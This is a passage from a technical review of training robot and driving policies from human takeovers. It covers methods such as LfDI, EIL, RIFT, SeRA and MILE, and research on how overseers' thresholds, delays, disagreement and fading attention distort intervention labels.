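These comparisons train a neural network $c(s,a)$ to estimate the cost of each step. Let $C_i$ and $C_j$ be the totals of its estimates over the two segments. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities, gives the chance that $i$ is the costlier one, and the loss is smallest when that chance is close to 1:

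$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}},\qquad L_{\text{pref}}=-\ln P(i\succ j).$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the network reverses them, the loss is 1.31.

Individual steps have no labels, but training can still assign different costs to steps within a segment. Ordinary lane-keeping appears in segments with and without takeovers, so raising its estimated cost raises the total for both kinds of segment and does not reduce the loss. Steering towards a parked van appears mostly before takeovers, so raising its cost does reduce the loss. With enough segments, the estimated cost should start to rise near the hazard onset, wherever that falls in the 30 steps.

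The comparisons leave one thing open. Adding 5 to the cost of every step raises both totals equally and leaves $P$ unchanged, so nothing fixes what a cost of zero means. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second loss. They take an action $a^*$ by the overseer, add random noise $\epsilon$ to it, and train the network to output the size of the noise:

$$L_{\text{expert}}=\big(c(s,a^*+\epsilon)-\lVert\epsilon\rVert\big)^2.$$

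The overseer's action then has a penalty of about zero, and the penalty grows with larger deviations from that action. The total loss is $\beta L_{\text{pref}}+L_{\text{expert}}$, where $\beta$ sets how much the comparisons count, plus a small term that penalizes large network weights.

Finally, the software trains a new policy $\pi$ from scratch to keep two quantities small (again with a penalty on large weights):

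$$c(s,\pi(s))^2+\lVert\pi(s)-a^*\rVert^2.$$

The first term applies to every step, including those before a takeover, where nobody demonstrated the right action. The second term, which encourages imitation of the overseer, applies only to steps where the overseer was driving.

### How well the comparisons worked

Zhu and colleagues tested the policies on three simulated roads. The table gives the share of runs that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

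| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.236 | 0.399 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.362 | 0.449 |
| EIL | 1.00 | 0.299 | 0.438 |
| Noised expert actions alone | 0.84 | 0.401 | 0.453 |
| Noised expert actions plus direct comparisons | 0.83 | 0.319 | 0.455 |

For the last row, people chose which of two recorded segments they preferred, at least as many times as they had intervened. LfDI did better than this method and used no human preferences. On the highway, it needed both parts of its loss. Noised actions alone gave a rate of 0.84, and comparisons without noised actions gave 0.99.

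The highway result is much stronger than the other two. LfDI's car covered 928 simulator units, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger's, though it drove slightly slower. At the intersection, the gap of 0.05 is not much larger than the standard deviation of either figure, and the two methods completed the turn about equally often. Other cars in that simulation sometimes crash into each other and block the road, so even an expert cannot always get through.

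Some of the highway gain came from extra data. Zhu and colleagues also recorded runs with no overseer and automatically gave every crash a rating of 4. HG-DAgger cannot use these runs because it learns only from human actions. Without them, LfDI's rate rose from 0.34 to 0.50, which is probably the fairer number to compare with 0.85. The highway test also had more than 2,200 interventions, the most of any test, which should help a method that learns from them.

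### Why Expert Intervention Learning was too optimistic

Late takeovers lead EIL to count some dangerous steps as good. The policy minimises the score, so mistakes that make a dangerous action look safe affect its driving most, even if random mistakes in the scores partly cancel out. Driving too fast is a likely example, because the car gets through many uneventful steps before it meets slower traffic, and EIL counts those steps as approved. On the highway, the EIL policy was the fastest of the five in the table but covered only 130 units before its runs ended.

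Marking the whole 30-step window as bad did not help either. With a 12-step delay, 18 of those steps are safe and look much like the driving in runs without a takeover. EIL marks that driving as good, so its penalties push similar steps in opposite directions.

The version in the table counted only the steps outside that window as good. This handles most late takeovers, but not dangerous driving that the overseer tolerated or never noticed. LfDI uses such driving only in comparisons with takeovers at the same or a higher tolerance.

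The test put EIL at a disadvantage because Zhu and colleagues gave overseers a target tolerance and raised it as the policy improved, so their data probably contains more late takeovers than a strict overseer's log would. However, EIL also came last on the simulated Humanoid body, with a reward of 2433 on the high-delay data, compared with 3344 for HG-DAgger and 3863 for LfDI.

### When the ratings are wrong

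In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the overseers' ratings with the target tolerances, which the overseers had treated only as guidance. The highway rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58, still well below the next best method's 0.83. Rough ratings are therefore better than none, but the experiment covered only the highway.

It also covered only one kind of error. An overseer who gives a rating of 3 or 4 admits to letting things go too far, and an employee might prefer to put down a 2. A rating that is too low does little harm when it describes a takeover, because the segment enters fewer comparisons. It does more harm when it describes a quiet segment. If the overseer's true tolerance was 3 but the record gives 1, the segment is treated as better than every takeover rated 1 or more, even though it may contain worse driving. Quiet segments are also the hardest to rate because there was no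 takeover to ask about, so their tolerance has to come from another source, such as the target for that run.

The model treats every kind of delay as tolerance. This fits an overseer who watches the car drift and waits to see whether it recovers. But an overseer who looks away for two seconds isn't applying any limit during that time, and a high $\alpha$ describes the lapse correctly only if they realise afterwards how bad things became.

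All the results come from simulations. The people controlled a car in a two-dimensional world with one input for acceleration and one for steering, and a crash had no consequences for them. Zhu and colleagues also used the cost function only to train policies. It might behave differently if used to block actions, because the second loss measures distance from the overseer's action rather than danger, so braking a little too early can be penalized as much as steering a little towards the van.

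### Leaving the cause to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can trace a late signal back to an earlier action by estimating the long-run value of each action. Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), the method in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, relies on this. The overseer has only an emergency stop, which ends the run. The step where they press it gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0.

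Suppose an action makes a stop unavoidable and the stop comes 12 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action's value is $-0.99^{12}$, or about −0.89 (ignoring the other terms in RIFT's objective). Just before that action, the car can still avoid the stop, so the value is near zero once the policy has learned to do so. The value therefore drops at the action that caused the stop, and no window or rating is needed to find it.

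The mathematical analysis assumes that the chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action. A slow overseer breaks this assumption because they may press the button after the car has recovered, which penalizes a harmless state. The experiments included overseers with a reaction delay, and RIFT improved on its starting policy across a range of overseers.

A policy that learns only to avoid interventions can also do so without completing the task. In a simulated moon landing, the overseer stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained this way with RLIF stayed away from the ground altogether. RIFT adds a penalty for departing from the starting policy, and its policy landed the craft. This works only if the starting policy is already somewhat competent at the task.

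### Extending a correction to what comes next

Another way to handle late takeovers is to help the overseer act sooner. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) does this in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The software predicts where the car would go if it repeated its proposed action for ten steps, or one second, and draws the path on the screen as a row of dots. If the dots lead to a crash, the overseer takes over before the car gets there.

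The steps before such a takeover may be perfectly safe, so Cai and colleagues extend the correction forwards instead of backwards. Suppose the policy proposed the action $a_n$ in state $s$ and the overseer chose $a_h$. The software records that $a_h$ is better than $a_n$ in $s$, and also in the first $L$ forecast states $\tilde{s}_1,\dots,\tilde{s}_L$, which the car never reached. Training then makes $a_h$ more probable than $a_n$ in each of these states, through the loss

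$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde{s}_i)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde{s}_i)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. A second loss trains the policy to copy the overseer's actions in the states where the overseer drove.

The overseer chose $a_h$ for $s$, so it suits the forecast states less and less well the further ahead they lie. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap in expected reward between the overseer and the trained policy is at most of the order of

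$$\sqrt{\varepsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}.$$

Here $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the error from reusing $a_h$ in states it was not meant for, $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the mismatch between the states in the preference data and the states the policy visits, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining training error. A larger $L$ reduces $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ but increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$. In the driving test, the best $L$ was 4 steps, or 0.4 seconds, and longer horizons eventually lowered the success rate.

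With a neural network as the overseer, a policy trained only to prefer $a_h$ to $a_n$ in the forecast states reached its destination in 81% of test drives. The success rate was 36% when the policy copied $a_h$ in those states and 42% when it ignored them.

With a human overseer and 10,000 steps of training, the method reached 76%, and the overseer drove for only 2,900 of those steps. The next best method reached 46%, and EIL reached 1%. Early takeovers may have hurt EIL, since it would have marked harmless steps before them as bad. But two other methods reached only 11% and 23% with the same small amount of training, so the timing of the takeovers explains at most part of EIL's poor result.

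The approach assumes that the overseer acts on the forecast in time. The display updates once a second, so a hazard that begins just after an update may not appear for most of a second. Cai and colleagues also tested a simpler forecast that treats all other vehicles as stationary. It did almost as well (78%), but it could not show a car about to cut in. If the overseer acts late, the correction starts from an already dangerous state, and the dangerous steps before it get no correction.

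### Relabelling the robot's own steps

Before a late takeover the robot takes actions it should not have taken, and nobody records what it should have done instead. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, fill in the missing actions later, using policies that have since learned from more corrections. Their method, SeRA, works on all the steps that the robot took on its own:

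1. The software saves a copy of the policy after every round of training.
2. Later copies propose actions for old recordings. In round 20, for example, copies 6 to 20 relabel the run from round 5.
3. The software accepts the newest copy's proposal if at least ten copies have made one and their proposals are close together.
4. Training raises the probability of any action that is at least as close to the accepted proposal as the robot's original action was.

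The last step allows for mistakes in the proposals. The further a proposal is from what the robot did, the wider the range of acceptable actions. If the two match, only that action is acceptable.

Li and colleagues compared SeRA with a policy that learned only from complete human corrections, and with a version of Sirius that gave the steps before a takeover zero weight and imitated the robot's other steps. They tested each method on five simulated tasks, once with fresh data and once with a fixed dataset. The Sirius version did worse than corrections alone in nine of the ten comparisons. On a three-piece assembly task with fixed data, it succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 93.3% for corrections alone and 98.9% for SeRA. The robot evidently also acted poorly outside the steps just before a takeover, so even a perfect label window would have left many poor actions in the data.

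Without the agreement test in step 3, success on the assembly task fell to 9.5%. On a real robot that picked two tomatoes and put them in a bowl, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 8 using corrections alone. A version that added leftover fragments of human control but did no relabelling succeeded in 12. This suggests that about half of the gain came from relabelling, though 20 trials give only a rough estimate.

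SeRA needs no estimate of the delay, because it relabels the robot's steps regardless of when the takeover happens. It assumes that later policies choose better actions, which depends on what the overseer has shown them. The simulated overseer in these tests always chose the best action and took over when the robot's action differed from that by more than a set amount. A human who always waits until the car is close to the van never demonstrates what to do when the drift begins. The later copies might then all agree on the same wrong action, and the agreement test would accept it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that copies can share errors.

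## Overseers who apply different or shifting standards

Two people can notice at the same instant that a car is drifting towards a parked van, but take control a second apart because one tolerates more risk than the other. Psychologists distinguish between how well a person can tell danger from safety and how readily they act on that impression.

### Discrimination and strictness

In signal detection theory, the overseer forms a noisy impression $x$ of how dangerous a situation is and intervenes when $x$ passes a threshold $k$. Suppose the impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in safe situations and on $d'$ in dangerous ones. The overseer's rates of missed dangers and false alarms are then

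$$m=\Phi(k-d'),\qquad f=\Phi(-k),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Researchers can also work backwards from the error rates. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, studied how people spot abnormal white blood cells, and used the standard formulas

$$d'=z(1-m)-z(f),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(1-m)+z(f)\big],$$

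where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. A $d'$ of 0 means the person is guessing. A negative $c$ belongs to a strict overseer and a positive $c$ to a lenient one. (Psychologists call the lenient setting "conservative", because the person rarely reports a target.)

The table shows four invented overseers who each judge 1,000 situations, 100 of them dangerous.

| Overseer | $d'$ | $k$ | Dangerous situations marked safe | Safe situations marked unsafe |
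|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 0.5 | 7 | 278 |
| Neutral | 2 | 1.0 | 16 | 143 |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.5 | 31 | 60 |
| Poor discrimination | 1 | 0.5 | 31 | 278 |

The lenient overseer and the one with poor discrimination miss the same number of dangers, but the second raises more than four times as many false alarms. Telling the lenient overseer to be stricter would reduce misses but increase false alarms, while the other overseer needs a better view or more training.

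If all the labels come from one lenient overseer with a steady threshold, the low blocker threshold described earlier can partly compensate for the leniency. If an overseer has trouble telling dangerous situations from safe ones and the mistakes are random, more data helps because the classifier can average over many similar situations. More data will not help if the overseer consistently misses one kind of hazard.

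### Two overseers in one dataset

When a classifier is trained on pooled labels from overseers with different standards, its output can depend on how much of the data each overseer contributed. Suppose one overseer intervenes whenever the time to collision falls below 2.0 seconds, another waits until it falls below 1.0, and the strict overseer contributes 70% of the data. If another car cuts in and leaves 1.5 seconds, the strict overseer always intervenes and the lenient one never does, so a well-trained classifier outputs 0.7.

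That number is the share of shifts the strict overseer worked, and it would be the same whether the chance of harm at 1.5 seconds was 5% or 95%. If the strict overseer had worked only 40% of the shifts, the classifier would output 0.4, and a blocker with a threshold of 0.5 would allow actions that it now stops. The two overseers agree above 2.0 seconds and below 1.0, so they disagree only in the range where the blocker's decision is hardest.

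The 0.7 also depends on the hazard appearing suddenly. When the car closes in gradually, the strict overseer takes over at 2.0 seconds, so the only policy steps at 1.5 seconds come from the lenient overseer's shifts. Those steps are all labeled safe unless the label window reaches back far enough to cover them. The classifier's output at 1.5 seconds could therefore be close to 0, even though the strict overseer supplied most of the data.

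The inputs may also reveal who was on shift. If the lenient overseer works nights, dark camera images will coincide with fewer interventions, and the trained blocker will be more lenient at night.

Recording the overseer's identity helps with these problems. A classifier that receives the identity $j$ as an extra input estimates $\Pr(\tilde{y}=1\mid s,a,j)$, which for the car that cuts in is 1 for the strict overseer and 0 for the lenient one. The engineer can then set the blocker to the stricter person's standard, although knowing each person's standard does not determine which one is right. Spencer and colleagues suggest a similar approach for EIL, treating learning from each expert as one of several related tasks, but leave it to future work.

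Experimental data also show this blurring of individual thresholds. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. People given no feedback drew the line in different places, so the average curve rose gradually from "not blue" to "blue". Their $d'$ was about the same as with feedback, so the gradual slope came from disagreement between people, not from each person being unsure. A classifier whose output rises slowly with danger may reflect the same kind of disagreement.

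### Experiments with programs as overseers

Spencer and colleagues directly tested how an overseer's strictness affects EIL by having a program oversee the simulated model car. The program scored every action with hand-tuned weights and took over when the learner's action scored worse than a threshold $B_E$. They tried five thresholds, from −1 (very strict) to 1 (very lenient), and after 200 time steps the best learner was one trained with a threshold between the extremes. A very strict overseer did much of the driving and kept the learner out of varied states that would have helped it learn faster. A very lenient one almost never stepped in, so the learner received neither corrections nor demonstrations.

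Each run used one program with one fixed threshold, so the sweep did not test pooled standards or a standard that changes during training.

In a second test, Spencer and colleagues used an inconsistent overseer, a neural network they had trained to play CarRacing, a simple driving game. The network scored the learner's steering to decide when to take over the driving. It often scored similar-looking frames very differently, so some bad states counted as good and vice versa. EIL and HG-DAgger at first needed fewer examples than DAgger to learn, but both then stopped improving.

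Spencer and colleagues take this as an indication of how a novice human might affect the system. In signal detection terms, though, the threshold stayed fixed and the impression was noisy, which is closer to poor discrimination than to a shifting standard. They also attribute the ceiling to inconsistency or poor driving by the expert, and the test can't separate the two because the same network supplied both the scores and the driving. HG-DAgger doesn't use the steps before a takeover and also reached the ceiling, so wrong labels on those steps cannot be the whole explanation.

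Both overseers were programs. The human who supervised the physical car was told to be as consistent as possible, and intervened at roughly the same estimated time to collision wherever the car was. This consistency is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it removes the variation that a group of ordinary overseers would introduce.

### How much people differ

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest human comparison. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. The robot's movements were recorded in advance, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened. Each person watched four runs and could intervene once in each, by giving the robot a new point to drive to.

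The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate users and the five experienced users. The experienced users gave the robot time to recover on its own, and one of them said afterwards that the intervention might have been unnecessary with a little more patience. An intermediate user described a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall.

Experience explains only a small part of the variation in timing. Judging by the residual variance, the timings of people with similar experience who watched the same run still had a standard deviation of more than a minute and a half. The statistical test also appears to have treated each person's four timings as independent, which would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

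Some of the differences between participants came from whether they noticed a mistake, rather than from their standards. In one run, the robot chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants recognised the mistake. The others may have been willing to intervene but saw no reason to.

After the novices' early interventions, the robot did not cover a significantly larger area than it did alone, whereas it covered more after interventions by intermediate and experienced users. Some of the novices' interventions may have been false alarms, but novices also chose worse points for the robot to drive to. Overseers' confidence did not reflect the quality of their interventions. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and intermediate users 4.2, so weighting each overseer's labels by stated confidence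 would have favoured the novices.

The robot in this study mostly failed by getting stuck or wasting time, and Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that stalled progress prompts people to step in. People may agree more closely about an imminent crash. But experts can disagree about hard cases even when judging a still image. Three specialists judged the blood-cell images, and all three agreed on 547 of 748, or 73%.

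### Standards that move as danger gets rarer

One person's standard can also change over time. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots between purple and blue, one at a time. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The shift still occurred when people were warned that blue dots would become rarer, told to be consistent, or paid for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, people stopped calling some dots blue that they had earlier called blue.

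The effect extended to judgements of threat. People judged a series of 800 computer-generated faces, and those who saw fewer threatening faces after the first 200 started to judge more of the neutral ones as threatening. Reviewers of 240 research proposals likewise rejected more of the ambiguous ones once clearly unethical proposals became rare.

Training a policy creates similar conditions, since dangerous moments become rarer as the policy improves. If overseers respond as the students did, they might take over in the tenth week for a wobble they would have let pass in the first. The later data would then contain more false alarms, and the takeover rate would understate how much the policy had improved.

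However, a long line of research finds that people who search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss a larger share of them as they become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, used dot experiments to trace the contradiction to feedback. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people without feedback called more dots blue, while people told after each answer whether it was correct called fewer dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they are saying yes and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and cut back. In a second experiment with shapes, people without feedback no longer widened the category if they had done the version with feedback first.

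The widening seems weaker outside the simplest laboratory tasks. In the blood-cell study by Lyu and colleagues, novices and medical professionals who had feedback became more lenient when the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. Without feedback, both groups shifted little or not at all. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews further tests, including one by Song and Wolfe that used moving road scenes. Participants in that test missed more of the rare hazards only when they had feedback. Without feedback they were comparatively strict, but not enough to count as the widening that Levari and colleagues described.

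The title of *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* suggests that the effect may extend to severe hazards. The paper draws on experiments in which people watched road clips lasting a third of a second. Hazards appeared in half of the clips in one session and, in most of the experiments, in 4% of the clips in the other.

Researchers also dispute the cause of the widening. Levari claims in the title of a 2022 paper (listed on PhilArchive) that range-frequency effects can "explain and eliminate" it. These effects arise because people judge an item by its place among the others they have seen. Another explanation is that each judgement depends partly on the previous few, which would make standards fluctuate even when the danger stays equally common. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that thresholds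 also carry over between blocks. An overseer who has just spent a week with a bad policy may therefore judge a better policy by that week's standard.

Which way an overseer would drift is hard to predict because the feedback is one-sided. A missed danger can end in a crash, but an unnecessary takeover usually goes unnoticed. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too quick to report cancer. Overseers who hear mainly about their misses might become stricter for the same reason. The evidence supports checking for drift more than assuming a direction. One way to check is to slip the same recorded clips into an overseer's work every few weeks.

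### Slow to react or slow to object

The time of a takeover depends on both the overseer's threshold and their reaction delay. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at constant speed, so the time to collision falls by one second every second. One overseer objects with 2.0 seconds left and takes 1.0 second to react. Another objects with 1.3 seconds left and takes 0.3 seconds to react. Both take over with 1.0 second left, so their logs are identical.

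At ten steps a second, the first overseer's judgement implies a label window of ten steps, and the second's implies a window of three. Faster controls would help the first overseer, while clearer instructions would help the second. An overseer whose attention lapses can also produce the same timing.

If the threshold is $\tau$ seconds to collision and the delay is $d$, the log contains only the difference $\tau-d$. Varying the speed $v$ does not separate the two, because the distance left at the takeover is always $v(\tau-d)$.

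The answer changes if the overseer judges by distance instead. Someone who objects when the car is $\theta$ metres away takes over at a distance of $\theta-vd$. If they take over with 1.5 metres left at 1 metre per second and 0.5 metres left at 3 metres per second, then the delay $d$ is 0.5 seconds and $\theta$ is 2 metres. But this calculation requires knowing that the person judges by distance, and it assumes the same delay at both speeds. The driving studies discussed earlier contradict the second assumption, since they found shorter takeover times in more urgent situations.

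Extra information can separate the two causes. Researchers can estimate the delay alone from sudden events that anyone would object to, such as a pedestrian stepping out, though the estimate is probably too short for slow drifts. They can also ask people directly, as LfDI does by having them rate how far things had gone. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* combines risk ratings with responses to 26 video clips of developing road hazards. Jiang and colleagues asked users for their reasons, and without the answers, experienced users' late interventions would have looked like slow reactions.

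### Modelling the decision to intervene

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build the threshold into the training of the policy. They assume that people step in when their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. Unlike in HIRL, the overseer has to predict the robot's action. The probability of an intervention in state $s$ is

$$\Pr(\text{intervene}\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat{\pi}}[\ln\pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s)]-c\big)\Big].$$

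Here $\pi_h$ is the probability that the human would choose each action, $\hat{\pi}$ is what the human expects the robot to do, and $c$ is the effort of intervening (not the $c$ of signal detection theory). The model assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so the difference between the logarithms equals the difference in value.

Suppose the overseer expects the car to drive on, but is 7.4 times as likely to choose braking as driving on. The logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so the chance of an intervention is $\Phi(2-1)$, or 84%, with $c=1$ and $\Phi(2-3)$, or 16%, with $c=3$. The effort term $c$ therefore works as an intervention threshold.

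Two neural networks approximate the unknown $\hat{\pi}$ and $\pi_h$, and the network for $\pi_h$ also becomes the robot's policy. Training adjusts both networks to predict when the person intervened and adjusts the policy to match what the person did during interventions, with equal weight on the two goals. Steps without an intervention also contribute, because the networks have to predict that the person would not intervene there.

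MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each on a real robot arm fitting an octagonal block through a hole, while the other imitation methods barely improved. In a study with ten people, MILE predicted interventions better than a plain neural network or always guessing that nobody would intervene. The simulated tests are weaker evidence that MILE's model describes people, because the simulated overseers followed the formula MILE uses.

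MILE does not estimate how strict each person is. Korkmaz and Bıyık set $c$ by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, and use the same value for everyone. MILE could naturally be extended to give each overseer a separate $c_j$, but a slow overseer could then get the same high value as a lenient one. The model uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it does not capture people who wait to see whether the robot recovers.

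They also assume that people can accurately predict what the robot will do. The tunnel study suggests that this accuracy varies with experience. A novice who expects a stuck robot to stay stuck will step in sooner than an experienced user who expects it to free itself, even if both would tolerate the same risk. Each overseer may therefore need a separate $\hat{\pi}$ as well as a separate $c$, and it isn't possible to tell from timing alone which one differs.

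### Estimating each overseer's error rates

When several people have judged the same situations, their disagreements can be used to estimate how often each person makes each kind of error. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this without knowing any of the true answers. Here, overseer $j$ has error rates $m_j$ and $f_j$ and gives situation $i$ the label $\tilde{y}_{ij}$, and $\mu_i$ is the estimated probability that situation $i$ was dangerous.

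1. Start with a guess for each $\mu_i$, such as the share of overseers who marked the situation unsafe.
2. Estimate everyone's error rates as if the guesses were right:
$$m_j=\frac{\sum_i\mu_i(1-\tilde{y}_{ij})}{\sum_i\mu_i},\qquad f_j=\frac{\sum_i(1-\mu_i)\,\tilde{y}_{ij}}{\sum_i(1-\mu_i)}.$$
3. Set $p$, the overall share of dangerous situations, to the average of the $\mu_i$, and update each $\mu_i$ by Bayes' rule:
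$$\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i}=\frac{p}{1-p}\prod_j L_{ij}.$$
The factor $L_{ij}$ is $(1-m_j)/f_j$ if overseer $j$ marked the situation unsafe and $m_j/(1-f_j)$ if they marked it safe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If 10% of situations are dangerous, an "unsafe" label from the strict overseer in the first table ($m=0.07$, $f=0.31$) alone raises the probability of danger to 25%, and one from the lenient overseer ($m=0.31$, $f=0.07$) alone raises it to 52%. If both say unsafe, it rises to 77%. If only the strict one does, the two labels cancel out and the probability stays at 10%. A majority vote would ignore these differences.

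*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar et al., 2010) trains the classifier at the same time. It replaces the overall share $p$ with the classifier's own estimate for each situation, $p_i=\sigma(w^\top x_i)$, where $x_i$ describes the situation, $w$ holds the classifier's weights and $\sigma$ again converts the result to a probability. The updated $\mu_i$ then serve as the classifier's training targets. This lets labels on similar situations support one another, so each situation needs fewer judges.

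In their basic forms, both methods assume that people's errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If low sun hides a cyclist from every overseer, they all mark the step safe, and the algorithm labels it safe too. Both methods also assume that each person's error rates are the same in every situation, which does not fit people with different thresholds. If 1.5 seconds to collision is dangerous, the lenient overseer in the two-person example misses every case at 1.5 seconds and none below 1.0 second, but a single $m_j$ averages these two rates. Rates that vary with the situation would fit better, but they take more data to estimate.

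### When only one person saw each situation

These methods need judgments from several people, which takeover logs rarely contain. A live drive usually has one overseer, and once they take the wheel, nobody else can face the same situation.

Counting the unknowns shows the difficulty. With one overseer and no description of the situations, the log gives a single number, the intervention rate

$$r_j=p(1-m_j)+(1-p)f_j,$$

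which has to determine $p$, $m_j$ and $f_j$. An overseer who intervenes in 10% of situations may be perfect, with 10% of them dangerous. Or 5% may be dangerous, and the overseer catches them all but raises false alarms in about 5% of the rest. Two people judging the same situations provide three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three people provide seven for seven, which is enough if their errors are independent and they do better than chance.

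Raykar and colleagues' method can compare overseers who never judged the same moment, provided they saw similar ones. But one overseer may supervise an early policy on a motorway at night while another supervises a later policy in a quiet suburb. A difference in their takeover rates could then come from the road, the policy or the person. Randomly assigning overseers to routes and policy versions makes the comparison fairer, though it doesn't show whose standard is right.

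Another option is to have several people judge a sample of recordings, as in the tunnel study. The engineer can use their judgments to estimate each overseer's error rates, then apply those rates to the rest of the log. The sample should include quiet stretches as well as takeovers. Otherwise, the judges will expect something to go wrong, and the sample will contain none of the dangers that the live overseer missed. It also helps to record how uncertain the judges are. The blood-cell specialists rated the difficulty of each image, and the researchers combined these ratings with the verdicts to place the images on a scale from least to most abnormal, instead of taking a majority vote.

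Recordings can also help to separate an overseer's delay from their threshold for taking over. If the live overseer later steps through the clip and marks the first moment at which they would object, the gap between that moment and the takeover estimates the delay. But during the review the overseer cannot feel the car sway, faces no risk, and may already know how the drive ended. Any of these could change their standard, and the estimate would then count that change as part of the delay.

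## Fatigue, distraction and growing trust

An overseer's threshold and reaction time matter only while the overseer is watching. When a system rarely fails, the overseer has little to do for long stretches, and their attention tends to fade. In the log, this inattention looks the same as approval.

### Attention over a single session

Research on the problem began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. To study this, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments the decline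 was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in driving. Participants sat in a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, as Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports, and reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. In a follow-up by the same group, responses to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

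Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer targets over time. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, describes three possibilities. People may become worse at telling targets from everything else (a lower $d'$, in the terms of the previous section), they may become more reluctant to report a target (a higher threshold $k$), or they may stop attending some of the time. Lapses of attention reduce both correct detections and false alarms, so they are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two.

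The neutral overseer in the previous section has a $d'$ of 2, misses 16% of dangers and raises false alarms in 16% of safe situations. If that person looks away 20% of the time, the miss rate rises to $0.2+0.8\times0.16$, or 33%, and the false-alarm rate falls to 13%. The standard formulas then give a $d'$ of 1.6 and a more lenient threshold, although the person's $d'$ and threshold while looking are the same as before. Asking the overseer to be stricter would cause more false alarms during the attentive periods, and the overseer would still miss the dangers that occur during lapses.

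Not every experiment finds a decline. In several studies from the 1960s, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for hours, and their performance fell little or not at all, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, also performed steadily. Supervising a car resembles these tasks in some ways, since the scene is complex and the overseers are often experienced. The simulator results suggest that a complex scene alone does not prevent the decline, but they do not establish whether trained overseers' performance also declines.

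### Missing what has become rare

The low-prevalence effect from the previous section can cause misses even when people have not been watching for long. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for a tool in cluttered images similar to luggage X-rays. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose about fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

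People are also more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. An overseer who sees a car cut in every day may therefore still often miss someone walking a bicycle across a main road.

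Part of the laboratory effect may not carry over to driving. People in these experiments press a key for "absent" after most images, and some misses happen because they press it too quickly out of habit. An overseer has no such key. Also, in the road-scene experiments described earlier, people missed rare hazards more often only when they received feedback.

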